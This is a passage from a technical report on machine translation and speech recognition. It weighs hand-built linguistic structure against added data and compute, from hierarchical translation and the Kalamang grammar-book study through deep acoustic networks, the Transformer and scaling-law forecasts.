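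They also checked whether the phrase-based system could produce the hierarchical system's translations, by forcing it to reproduce the hierarchical output for 1,664 Chinese sentences. It reproduced 1,466 of them, or 88 percent, but in 83 percent of these cases it gave a better score to a translation of its own. Zollmann and colleagues therefore thought that better scoring of word order might narrow the gap. One of the translations it could not reproduce failed for the trivial reason that the system had no way to drop the Chinese word for "already".

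The hierarchical system's gain over the phrase-based system depended on a huge number of specific rules, many of them tied to particular words, rather than on a few common patterns built around prepositions and the like. Only a large text can supply so many rules. Zollmann and colleagues tested the effect of deleting the rare ones. When they kept only rules that occurred at least 16 times in the Chinese training text, the average score fell from 37.8 to 37.0, exactly the phrase-based score. At a threshold of 128, it fell to 35.9. Part of the loss arises because the system can only join pieces in their original order when it has no suitable rule.

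The engineering gives some support to Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge makes extra computation harder to use. A system with nested rules builds a translation from the inside out, so it has to store the words at both ends of every fragment for the language model to score later. The number of fragments to keep separate grows exponentially with the length of the n-grams, so most earlier syntax-based systems had used much smaller language models. Zollmann and colleagues solved the problem with a better algorithm, which stored only as many words as appeared together in the language model.

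### Parts of speech

Part-of-speech models come closer to the pattern that Sutton describes. They predict the category of the next word, such as noun or verb, instead of the word itself. Because there are only 40 to 100 categories, compared with perhaps a million words, even sequences of seven categories occur often enough to count. A text may lack the phrase "controversial press statements", but it will contain plenty of adjectives followed by nouns.

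Parts of speech had not helped Jelinek's group at IBM, and in translation the results varied with the amount of data. Monz cites an experiment by Koehn and Hoang in which a part-of-speech model added 0.86 BLEU points to a German–English system with little training data. He concludes from this and similar work that the gains decline substantially with more data. In another case, a model with more detailed grammatical categories stopped helping once the researchers gave the basic system a learned model of how particular phrases move. Monz's own Arabic system had a language model trained on 630 million words, and adding a part-of-speech model raised its average score from 45.63 to 45.70. The score rose 0.38 points on news text and fell 0.13 on web text.

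Monz also ran an experiment that involved no translation, and it suggests why part-of-speech categories help so little. He cut good English sentences into chunks of about three words, shuffled the chunks 500 times for each sentence, and checked whether each model gave higher probabilities to the orders with higher BLEU scores. The correlation was 0.71 for the word model and 0.01 for the part-of-speech model. Knowing that adjectives precede nouns helps little without knowing which adjective belongs with which noun.

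He then built a separate part-of-speech model for every combination of word and category, about 150,000 models. The model for "told", for example, learns which categories tend to surround that verb. On Arabic news, this system scored about one point higher than the one without any part-of-speech model, and both used the same large word model. The categories had been of little use as general facts about English, but became useful once each word had its own statistics. The deleted rules in the hierarchical system suggest the same thing.

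Some reported gains can't be credited specifically to hand-built structure or to more data. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* reports a gain of up to 1.6 BLEU points from combining language models that track grammar with n-grams from up to a trillion words of web text. The combined gain doesn't show how much the grammar models would have added to a system that already used the web n-grams.

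### A language with one grammar book

Wilks expected rule-based translation to last longest where parallel text is scarce. Most of the world's languages have very little of it, but more than half have both a dictionary and a grammar. Language models renewed interest in these books, because a prompt can include a whole book along with a request to translate.

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, has become the standard example. It has a recent 500-page grammar, and researchers consider it absent from the models' training data. Using a test called Machine Translation from One Book, Tanzer and colleagues reported that a language model could learn to translate Kalamang from the grammar. The test had not separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences, so the result was not clearly the rare success for linguistics that it seemed to be.

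In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into its examples and its explanations and gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either part or both. They scored the translations of 100 test sentences with CHRF++, which measures matching words and runs of letters on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model received | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
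| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations without the examples | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences with translations | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same examples with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book and the word list | 108,600 | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| Five examples for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

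The explanations make up about four fifths of the book but added almost nothing to what the examples provided. Translation into Kalamang scored 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the glossed examples. Translation from Kalamang scored 34.7 with an extract of the book's examples and word pairs, slightly higher than with the whole book.

The explanations were still much better than nothing, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the many Kalamang words in the explanations rather than to the model learning grammar. Across all their settings, the score rose almost linearly with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Any separate effect of the grammar was too small to detect, though with 100 test sentences and a limited number of settings, only a fairly large effect would have shown up.

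Aycock and colleagues conclude that, for translation, effort is better spent collecting parallel sentences than describing a language's grammar. But their results also show gains from other hand-built structure, namely dictionaries and glosses. Adding the word list to the whole book gained 3.9 points in one direction and 5.2 in the other. In a gloss, a linguist writes the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word underneath it, so the Kalamang for "fish" in "the dog ate the fish" is marked as the object. Adding glosses to the examples gained 7.1 points when translating into Kalamang but lost 0.3 in the other direction. Word lists and glosses both give the meanings of particular words, which a model cannot work out from general principles of grammar.

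The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent. Giving the model a whole Guarani grammar lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2 when translating into Guarani and from 41.3 to 38.7 when translating out of it. Giving it only the examples changed these scores by less than a point. For Nepali, nothing made much difference.

Grammatical facts did help a little with grammatical tasks when they were given in a compact form. Aycock and colleagues replaced the book's explanations with a list of Kalamang's features, such as its word order, taken from a database of the world's languages. With this list and the examples, the model was up to three percentage points better at telling a correct sentence from a scrambled one than with the examples alone. Its accuracy at writing glosses was 46.1 percent with the list and the examples, 45.4 percent with the examples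 alone, and 40.1 percent with the whole book.

The study used two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which were small even then. Applying a written rule to a new sentence takes several steps of reasoning, and language models have become much better at that since. A current model may well get more out of the explanations. The result about vocabulary should last longer, since a model can't work out a Kalamang word by reasoning if the word is in neither the prompt nor the training data.

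### What a decisive experiment would look like

These results suggest that, as a rough rule, more text reduced the value of hand-built structure that supplied facts the system could learn from text, such as the usual order of adjectives and nouns. The structure that stayed useful let the system do something that more text alone did not, such as moving a phrase together with everything inside it. A dictionary for a language with almost no text, such as Kalamang, supplies facts that could also be learned from more text. One would therefore expect the dictionary to contribute less if millions of translated Kalamang sentences became available, though nobody can test that today.

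One can make the question more exact. Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012), in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data*, trained phrase-based systems on up to 18 million French–English sentence pairs and five million Chinese–English ones. The scores followed a simple formula closely:

BLEU = a + b × log₂(number of sentence pairs)

Here b is the gain from each doubling of the data. On text like the training data, b was about 2.1 points for Chinese and 1.5 for French. On news from other sources, it was about 0.6 for both. The gains showed no sign of slowing at the largest sizes.

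Hand-built structure can change either number in this formula. If it raises a and leaves b unchanged, it adds the same number of points at every size. If it raises a but lowers b, the system without it will eventually catch up, as Sutton expects.

A constant gain from syntax can be worth as much as doubling the data. In the Chinese experiment of Zollmann and colleagues, a tenfold increase in parallel text, or 3.3 doublings, added 3.1 points to the phrase-based system, which is 0.93 per doubling. The 0.9 points from syntax were therefore worth about as much as a second collection of 15 million sentence pairs. Turchi and colleagues warn, however, that moderate increases in data are likely to dwarf small improvements to a model. Which is the better guide depends on how much more data helps with the text being translated. If each doubling adds 2.1 points, about 35 percent more data matches a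 gain of 0.9 points. If each doubling adds 0.6, matching it takes nearly three times as much data. Structure should therefore hold its value best on text unlike the training data, where added data helps less. The human judges of 2006 preferred Systran on such text.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers would train systems with and without the grammar on a wide range of data sizes and compare how quickly their scores improve with more data. The range matters more than the precision of each score. If syntax lost 0.1 points of its advantage with every doubling of the data, a tenfold increase would reduce the advantage by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from the noise in the Chinese results. A 500-fold increase would reduce it by 0.9, enough to eliminate it. Both systems would need the same language model and the same freedom to move words, and human judges should check the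 output.

Turchi and colleagues had most of this in place. They trained their Chinese system on ten random samples at each size, from 10,000 sentence pairs to half of the full set of five million, and tested it on four kinds of text. They considered adding hierarchical and syntax-based systems but decided against it because running them at that scale would have meant solving several practical problems first.

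## How much of the neural gains came from compute and how much from new methods

Neural networks displaced the statistical systems in both fields between about 2010 and 2017. A forecaster would have expected steady improvement from the rapid growth in training data and computing power alone, but the new methods also contributed. When researchers trained old and new systems on the same data, the old ones would often have needed several times as much data or computation to match the new ones. Dividing the whole improvement between scale and method is harder, because some of the new methods helped far more with a lot of data than with a little.

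### One new part in an old recogniser

In 2010 a leading speech recogniser was still a hidden Markov model, with thousands of states for parts of sounds in context. It used Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves, to measure how well a short slice of sound fitted each state. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network, which has many layers of simple units between its input and its output. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain how such a network fits into the recogniser:

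1. A conventional recogniser lines up the training recordings with their transcripts, which labels every slice of sound with a state.
2. The network receives a slice together with the five slices on either side of it, and learns to predict the label.
3. On new speech, the network outputs P(state|sound) for every state. The hidden Markov model needs P(sound|state), so the recogniser converts one into the other with Bayes' theorem:

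P(sound|state) = P(state|sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

P(sound) drops out, as P(A) did in IBM's formula, so the recogniser only has to divide the network's output by how common the state is in the training data. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and one state of "t" 0.2. If silence makes up 25 percent of the training slices and that state 1 percent, their scores are 2 and 20, so "t" is the better fit.

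The pronunciation lexicon, the trigram language model and the search stayed the same, so a change in the error rate measures the effect of the new component fairly directly.

### What 309 hours of speech could do

Seide and colleagues trained both versions on 309 hours of telephone calls from a collection called Switchboard. Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in a shorter paper with the same title, set the results beside those of the best Gaussian system their group had ever built, which had learned from about 2,000 hours of calls. The table gives word error rates in percent:

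| System | Training speech | 2003 test, Fisher calls | 2003 test, Switchboard calls | 2000 test, Switchboard calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 27.4 | 37.6 | 23.6 |
| Deep network | 309 hours | 18.5 | 27.5 | 16.1 |
| Gaussian mixtures, with extra processing | 2,000 hours | 18.6 | 25.2 | 17.1 |

On the Fisher calls, the network matched a system trained on about 6.5 times as much speech (2,000 hours versus 309). A forecaster who knew only the amount of data would have predicted no difference between the first two rows.

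The multiple is rough. The larger Gaussian system also adapted to each speaker and combined several passes over each recording, and without these techniques it would probably have needed more than 2,000 hours to do as well. But it beat the network by 2.3 points on one of the three tests. The network's language model had also learned from transcripts of the larger collection, though the network itself trained on none of those recordings.

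Hinton and colleagues break down the improvement on the Fisher calls:

| Model, trained on 309 hours | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 | 29.4 |
| The same, with neighbouring slices as input | 45.1 | 25.7 |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 19.6 |
| The same, with training labels recomputed | 45.1 | 18.6 |
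| The same, with two thirds of the parameters removed | 15.2 | 18.5 |

The largest gain, 6.1 of the 8.9 points, came from arranging the same number of parameters in seven layers instead of one. A parameter needs about the same arithmetic per slice in any layer, so neither network size nor computation per slice explains this gain. The final network had about half as many parameters as the Gaussian mixtures.

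The benefit varied considerably between tasks. With 50 hours of broadcast news, a deep network lowered the error rate only from 18.8 to 17.5 percent. At Google, a network trained on 5,870 hours of voice input got 12.3 percent of words wrong, compared with 16.0 percent for a Gaussian system trained on far more speech. IBM also used a deep network to supply measurements to Gaussian mixtures. This lowered the error rate by 1.3 points with 50 hours of training speech but only 0.5 with 430 hours, so a multiple measured with one amount of data may not hold for another.

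As deep networks improved recognition, they also made some built-in knowledge about speech less useful. Older recognisers often corrected for the length of each speaker's vocal tract. According to Hinton and colleagues, such corrections helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because deep networks learn similar corrections in their lower layers. Zue had expected knowledge of this kind to remain useful.

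### Recognisers that spell

The 2011 network still needed a lexicon, and an older recogniser to label its training data. The system that Hannun, Case and colleagues described in *Deep Speech* (2014) needed neither. It was built at the Chinese company Baidu and used a recurrent network, which processes the sound in order and carries information from each step to the next.

At every step the network gives a probability to each letter, a space, and a "blank". A program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks to produce the transcript, so "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter falls in the recording. Deep Speech had an error rate of 16.0 percent on the full 2000 test, which includes harder calls than the Switchboard part in the table above.

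A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), from the same laboratory, used a deeper network and nearly eight times as much computation for each training example. It also used 11,940 hours of English, up from a little over 7,000. Errors fell by up to 43 percent, but because so much changed at once, we can't tell from that figure how much each change contributed.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of design. They trained networks with 38 million parameters each but different numbers of recurrent layers. The error rate was 13.55 percent with one recurrent layer and 10.83 percent with seven. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, lowered the second figure to 9.52 percent. Together, the two changes removed 30 percent of the errors without making the network larger. But batch normalisation made the network with one recurrent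 layer slightly worse, so the value of one new method can depend on another.

Computing power also helped indirectly, by letting Amodei and colleagues try many more designs. Training a model took three to six weeks on one graphics chip but three to five days on 16. Quick test runs had helped the HARPY team in the same way in the 1970s.

Dropping the lexicon made recognisers simpler. To test whether it also made them better, Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2017), in *No Need for a Lexicon?*, trained networks on 12,500 hours of Google voice searches. Some networks produced letters, while others produced speech sounds, which a hand-made lexicon and a separate language model then turned into words.

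| Network | Letters, word error rate | Speech sounds and lexicon, word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Stronger | 8.0% | 8.6% |

This is close to the test that defenders of structure needed the lexicon to pass, and it failed. In Jelinek's figures from decades earlier, phonetic pronunciations had been worth 32 percentage points over spelling. Sutton would expect that advantage to vanish, but more data does not explain the difference between the two rows, because both networks had the same 12,500 hours. Letters pulled ahead only with the better network. Sainath and colleagues suggest that a stronger network gains more from learning sounds, spelling and word order together.

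The lexicon still helped with names and rare words. The system that used it wrote "Charles Lindbergh" where the other wrote "Lindberg", though the first system's language model, trained on a billion words, may also have helped. But a single lexicon for several varieties of English did badly. For Indian English, the error rate was 31.6 percent with the lexicon and 18.4 percent with letters.

### Encoders, decoders and attention

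Neural translation uses an encoder and a decoder, as Whisper does. The encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. Early systems compressed the whole source sentence into one list of fixed length and translated long sentences badly.

Attention gives the decoder access to every source word. Before writing each new word, it goes through these steps:

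1. It computes a query, a list of numbers based on the translation so far.
2. It compares the query with a list for each source word, called a key, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A higher total means a better match.
3. It divides the totals by the square root of the length of the lists and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It uses the weights to average a further set of lists, the values, which carry information about each source word.

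Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Softmax is the conversion into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Suppose that a system is translating "the black cat" into French and the three words score 1, 2 and 4. Their weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the next word depends mostly on "cat" and will probably be "chat".

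As with IBM's word alignments, nobody tells the system which words correspond. But Koehn and Knowles (2017) found in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that attention sometimes differs sharply from a word alignment. When translating a verb, for example, a system may also give weight to the verb's subject.

Most of the early systems with attention were recurrent. A recurrent network needs the result for one word before it can process the next, so it cannot process all the words of a sentence at once during training. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and let the words within each sentence attend to one another directly, a design they named the Transformer. It connects any two words in a single step, however far apart they are. Church's example of "man" and "is" required connecting distant words, which n-gram models could not do. Because attention by itself ignores word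 order, the Transformer adds numbers that encode each word's position.

### Operations and scores side by side

Vaswani and colleagues also estimated the number of operations used to achieve each score, a figure missing from the contests since 1976. The competing systems included GNMT, which Google had put into its translation service in 2016. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks, which multiplies the training compute.

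| System | English–German, operations (10¹⁸) | English–German, BLEU | English–French, operations (10¹⁸) | English–French, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, base | 3.3 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 |
| ConvS2S | 9.6 | 25.16 | 150 | 40.46 |
| Mixture of experts | 20 | 26.03 | 120 | 40.56 |
| GNMT | 23 | 24.6 | 140 | 39.92 |
| Transformer, big | 23 | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 77 | 26.36 | 1,200 | 41.29 |
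| GNMT ensemble | 180 | 26.30 | 1,100 | 41.16 |
| Deep-Att | – | – | 100 | 39.2 |
| Deep-Att ensemble | – | – | 800 | 40.4 |

In the German test, the smaller Transformer beat every rival, including an ensemble that used 55 times as much computation. That comparison overstates the Transformer's advantage, because ensembles use computing power inefficiently. The best single-model rival used six times as much computation as the smaller Transformer and scored 1.3 points lower. The larger Transformer scored 3.8 points higher than GNMT with the same amount of computation.

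A forecaster who ranked the seven German systems by compute would not have predicted the order of their scores. The rank correlation between compute and score is 0.04, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

Compute predicted translation scores much better within a single design. The larger Transformer used seven times as many operations in training as the smaller one and scored 1.1 BLEU points higher from English to German and 3.7 higher from English to French. The GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles also used more compute than the single models and scored higher in both languages.

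The French results are kinder to the forecaster. The smaller Transformer came last, with about a thirtieth of the computation of its cheapest rival. Without the larger Transformer, the rank correlation is 0.83, so compute would have been a good guide to the systems that already existed. Adding the larger Transformer, which came first with less than a quarter of any rival's computation, halves the correlation to 0.42. (The paper's table and abstract give its score as 41.8, but the text gives 41.0, which would put it just behind two of the ensembles.)

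### Little text and much text

The Transformer's rivals in this table were all neural. Koehn and Knowles compared neural translation with the older phrase-based kind, using English–Spanish parallel text in amounts from 0.4 million to 385.7 million words:

| English words in the parallel text | Phrase-based, BLEU | Neural, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
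| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With the least training text, the neural system's output was unrelated to the source. It translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that means roughly "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". As the amount of text grew, its scores rose much faster than the phrase-based system's and overtook them at about 15 million words. Over the four doublings from 24.1 million words to the full collection, the neural system gained 1.35 points per doubling and the phrase-based system gained 0.93.

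Training the phrase-based system's language model on a further two billion words raised the system's best score to 30.4, so extra Spanish text made up most of the difference. The neural system was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. When Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on legal text, the neural one scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. A neural system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls".

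These results seemed to show that neural methods need a great deal of data. But Koehn and Knowles had used settings meant for large collections. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a recurrent neural system to small ones, without giving it any extra text. Their BLEU scores for German–English talks were:

| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
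| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural, original settings | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| Neural, adapted | 16.57 | 32.80 |

With the original settings, the neural system was still behind at 3.2 million words, but after the changes it was ahead at 100,000, so the crossing point fell by a factor of at least 32 on the same test. The factor is 150 when measured from Koehn and Knowles's 15 million words, but they used different languages and texts.

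This result depended on improved methods as well as tuning. Improvements to the network's design and training that had become common by then raised the score from 0 to 7.2. Reducing the vocabulary from about 14,000 word pieces to 2,000 added 4.9 points, because a small collection contains too few examples of rare pieces. Randomly hiding whole words and parts of the network during training added another 3.5 points by keeping the network from memorising its few examples. The same settings also beat the phrase-based system in Korean, by 10.37 to 6.57, without further tuning.

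Sennrich and Zhang's results also show why no single percentage can divide the gains between data and method. Going from the phrase-based system with little text to the adapted neural system with more text adds 16.93 points. One can split this in two ways:

- If the method changes while there is little text, it adds 0.70 points, and the extra text then adds 16.23.
- If the text grows while the method is still phrase-based, it adds 10.73 points, and the new method then adds 6.20.

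The new method accounts for 4 percent of the gain when measured without the additional text and 37 percent when measured with it. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the neural method makes better use of additional text, so 5.5 of the 16.93 points require both changes together. The larger figure is the share of the gain that would have been lost without the new method.

### Why neural networks did not win in 1990

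The case for computing power rests partly on timing. Researchers tried neural networks in speech recognition around 1990, using them to score states much as Seide and colleagues later did. According to Hinton and colleagues, neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could train networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Networks with a single hidden layer improved too little on Gaussian mixtures to displace them. Graphics chips later made training ten to a hundred times faster.

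The history of pre-training strengthens this case. In pre-training, the layers learn patterns in the sound, one layer at a time, before the network sees any labels. Yu and colleagues listed it with graphics chips as a key reason for their success. But on the Switchboard calls it improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, and researchers soon found that choosing the initial parameters carefully gave most of the same benefit. If the most celebrated new idea was almost unnecessary, hardware and data must have mattered more than people first thought.

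However, researchers in 1990 were also missing the idea of training networks to predict the thousands of states for sounds in context. Early networks predicted plain speech sounds instead, because researchers had long assumed that a network could not predict so many categories accurately. Hinton and colleagues report that once networks did predict these states, even one with two hidden layers and no pre-training could beat the best Gaussian systems. Some of the networks of the 1990s already had two hidden layers, but predicting thousands of states takes a lot of computation, so it's unclear whether anyone could have made the idea work much earlier.

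Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. A good idea can look like a failure until suitable machines exist, and specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas they don't suit.

The history of speech networks fits the claim that good ideas can look like failures. It fits the rest of the argument less well, because deep networks beat Gaussian mixtures even though the large clusters of ordinary computers available in 2012 suited the mixtures better. Hinton and colleagues called this poorer fit the networks' biggest disadvantage.

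The Transformer is a more plausible winner of the lottery, because its designers removed recurrence partly so that chips could do more work at once. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the operations in the table by multiplying the training time, the number of chips and the speed of each chip. For the larger Transformer, eight chips running for 3.5 days at about 9.5 trillion operations a second each comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹. This method also counts the time chips spend waiting for earlier results, as they often do with a recurrent network. Some of the Transformer's apparent reduction in operations may therefore come from keeping the chips busier rather than from needing less arithmetic.

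### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such savings more systematically in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, as language models. To reach the same prediction error as the Transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations at a fairly high error and 29 times as many at a lower error, which takes more computation to reach. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

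Most of the smaller improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, by contrast, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The savings also overlapped. At small scale, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together cut compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7.

For the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered saved a factor of 3,360 over the LSTM. The early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training text for another 3.7. Since savings multiply, they measure shares with logarithms:

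log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 0.88

So 88 percent of the estimated progress came from two innovations whose benefits depend on scale. The Transformer was a new learning method, but most of its advantage would not have appeared without more compute. Forecasters would have badly underestimated it if they had measured it only on small models, and their errors would have kept growing if they had extrapolated from LSTMs based on compute alone.

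The larger figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to the much larger compute budgets of 2023, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They cite a speech study by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did, but also a translation study by Bansal and colleagues in which the choice of design made little difference to the rate of improvement.

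Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained language models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, less than half as many as the larger Transformer of 2017 used. Newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs and training procedures reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

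The data improved partly because there was more of it, but much of the improvement came from better selection. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection started from a far larger share of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would help a model most. Such filtering is a form of ingenuity, and in this report's terms it is closest to a learning method because it contains no rules of grammar. It also qualifies the claim by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira that the size of a web collection outweighs its faults. At least for small models, removing the faults helped a great deal. Patel and Han expect larger models to benefit less because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

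Patel and Han also warn against reading the factor of 3.7 as the full value of the new designs. Many of the changes kept training from breaking down as models and clusters of chips grew. Such changes show almost no benefit in small experiments, because a small model would have trained without them.

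## How well compute predicts scores, and scores predict ability

A forecast based on training compute has to predict a test score from the compute, and then predict from the score what the system can do for its users. Researchers have often predicted scores very well within a single design and dataset. The second prediction is less reliable, because a score depends on the recordings or texts in the test as well as on the system.

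### A curve with three constants

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger random samples of the same data. They did this for speech recognition, translation, language modelling and image classification, and found the same kind of curve each time:

ε(m) = αm^β + γ

Here m is the amount of training data and ε is the error on new examples. The constant α sets the height of the curve, and the negative exponent β sets how steeply the error falls. The last term, γ, is the error that remains however much data one adds, for example because some of the labels are wrong. This is a scaling law for data. Other researchers replace m with the number of parameters or the training compute.

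While γ is small compared with the rest of the error, multiplying the data by a fixed factor removes the same proportion of the error each time. For speech, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of −0.299, so ten times as many recordings multiply the error by 10^−0.299, or about half. For translation, the exponent was about −0.128, so ten times as much parallel text leaves 74 percent of the error, and halving the error takes about 225 times as much text.

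The curve has limits at both ends. With very little data a network does no better than guessing, and once its error is close to the floor γ, more data stops helping. The network also has to grow with the data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different speech networks had the same exponent. If this were always true, researchers could compare designs on small samples and expect the winner to stay ahead at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues found otherwise when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, and so did Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained both kinds of network to predict the next moments of sound in voice commands to Amazon's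 devices. They measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which here is the distance between the predicted and real sound. Halving the part of the loss above the floor took 63.5 times as much computation with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a Transformer, although the LSTM was better at small sizes.

### Forecasts from small experiments

In translation, the loss depends on the probability the model gives each correct next word. *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Gordon, Duh and Kaplan, 2021) measured this loss for small Transformers translating into English from Russian, German and Chinese. It fitted a curve relating the loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data. Refitting the curve using only the models trained on 3 to 6 percent of the data changed the exponents by at most 0.026, so a forecaster could have stopped there and saved most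 of the compute.

They also linked the loss to BLEU:

BLEU ≈ C × e^(−kL)

L is the loss, and C and k are constants that must be refitted for each language pair. The link between loss and BLEU score is close for good systems but noisy below a score of about 15. Gordon and colleagues used it to project that spending about $60,000 on new translations would double a small Tagalog or Swahili collection and add 10 to 15 BLEU points.

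Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, worked with much larger models and 2.2 billion English–German sentence pairs. They fitted a curve to models in which only the encoder or only the decoder grew, then used it to predict the loss of models in which both grew, up to more than 3 billion parameters. The predictions accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation in the results. But the total number of parameters was not enough to predict the loss, because enlarging the decoder lowered it more than enlarging the encoder did.

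| Researchers | What they measured | What they varied | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hestness and colleagues | Wrong characters in speech recognition | Up to 11,940 hours of speech | −0.299 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Wrong word pieces in translation | Up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | About −0.128 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Loss in translation | Up to 51 million sentence pairs | −0.35 to −0.43 |
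| Gordon and colleagues | Loss in translation | 393,000 to 56 million parameters | −0.11 to −0.13 |
| Droppo and Elibol | Loss in predicting sound | Training compute, LSTM | −0.167 |
| Droppo and Elibol | Loss in predicting sound | Training compute, Transformer | −0.197 |

Exponents are comparable only between rows that use the same measure. For the same image classifiers, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of −0.309 when the first guess had to be right and −0.488 when any of five guesses could be.

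### A forecast for Whisper

OpenAI's figures for Whisper make it possible to try the formula on word error rates. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained a version with 769 million parameters on samples of their collection and on the whole of it. The table gives word error rates in percent for some of the sizes, with forecasts that use only the first three rows:

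| Hours of training audio | English, average of 12 tests | Many languages, one test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 (forecast) | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| 681,070 (measured) | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The English forecast works like this. Each of the first three rows has four times as much audio as the one before, and under the formula every such step shrinks the distance to the floor by the same factor:

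(14.4 − γ) / (30.5 − γ) = (10.9 − γ) / (14.4 − γ)

Solving this gives a floor γ of 9.93 and a factor of 0.217. The full collection is 12.5 times as large as the third sample, which makes 1.82 fourfold steps. The distance to the floor should then be

(10.9 − 9.93) × 0.217^1.82 ≈ 0.06

and the error rate 9.99, which is very close to the measured 9.9. This is less impressive than it looks, since the curve was already almost flat and anyone might have guessed a figure a little below 10.9.

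The same calculation for many languages misses by almost ten points. Error rates had followed a power law up to 54,000 hours, and the first three rows showed no sign that this would change. Radford and colleagues suggest that either the models may have been too small or too briefly trained for so much audio, or the gains from adding data may be running out. A forecaster would want to know which, because a larger model would help only in the first case.

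### Size, compute and hours in 150 languages

In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper-style speech recognisers with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of speech. They found that some measures of scale predict word error rates much better than others. With a separate curve fitted for each language, the number of parameters had an R² (the share of the variation in results that the curve accounts for) of about 0.95. Training compute had an R² of about 0.82 in a test on three languages, but only among models of the same size. Smaller models reached a given error rate with less compute, so compute is a poor guide to error rates unless the model's size is also known.

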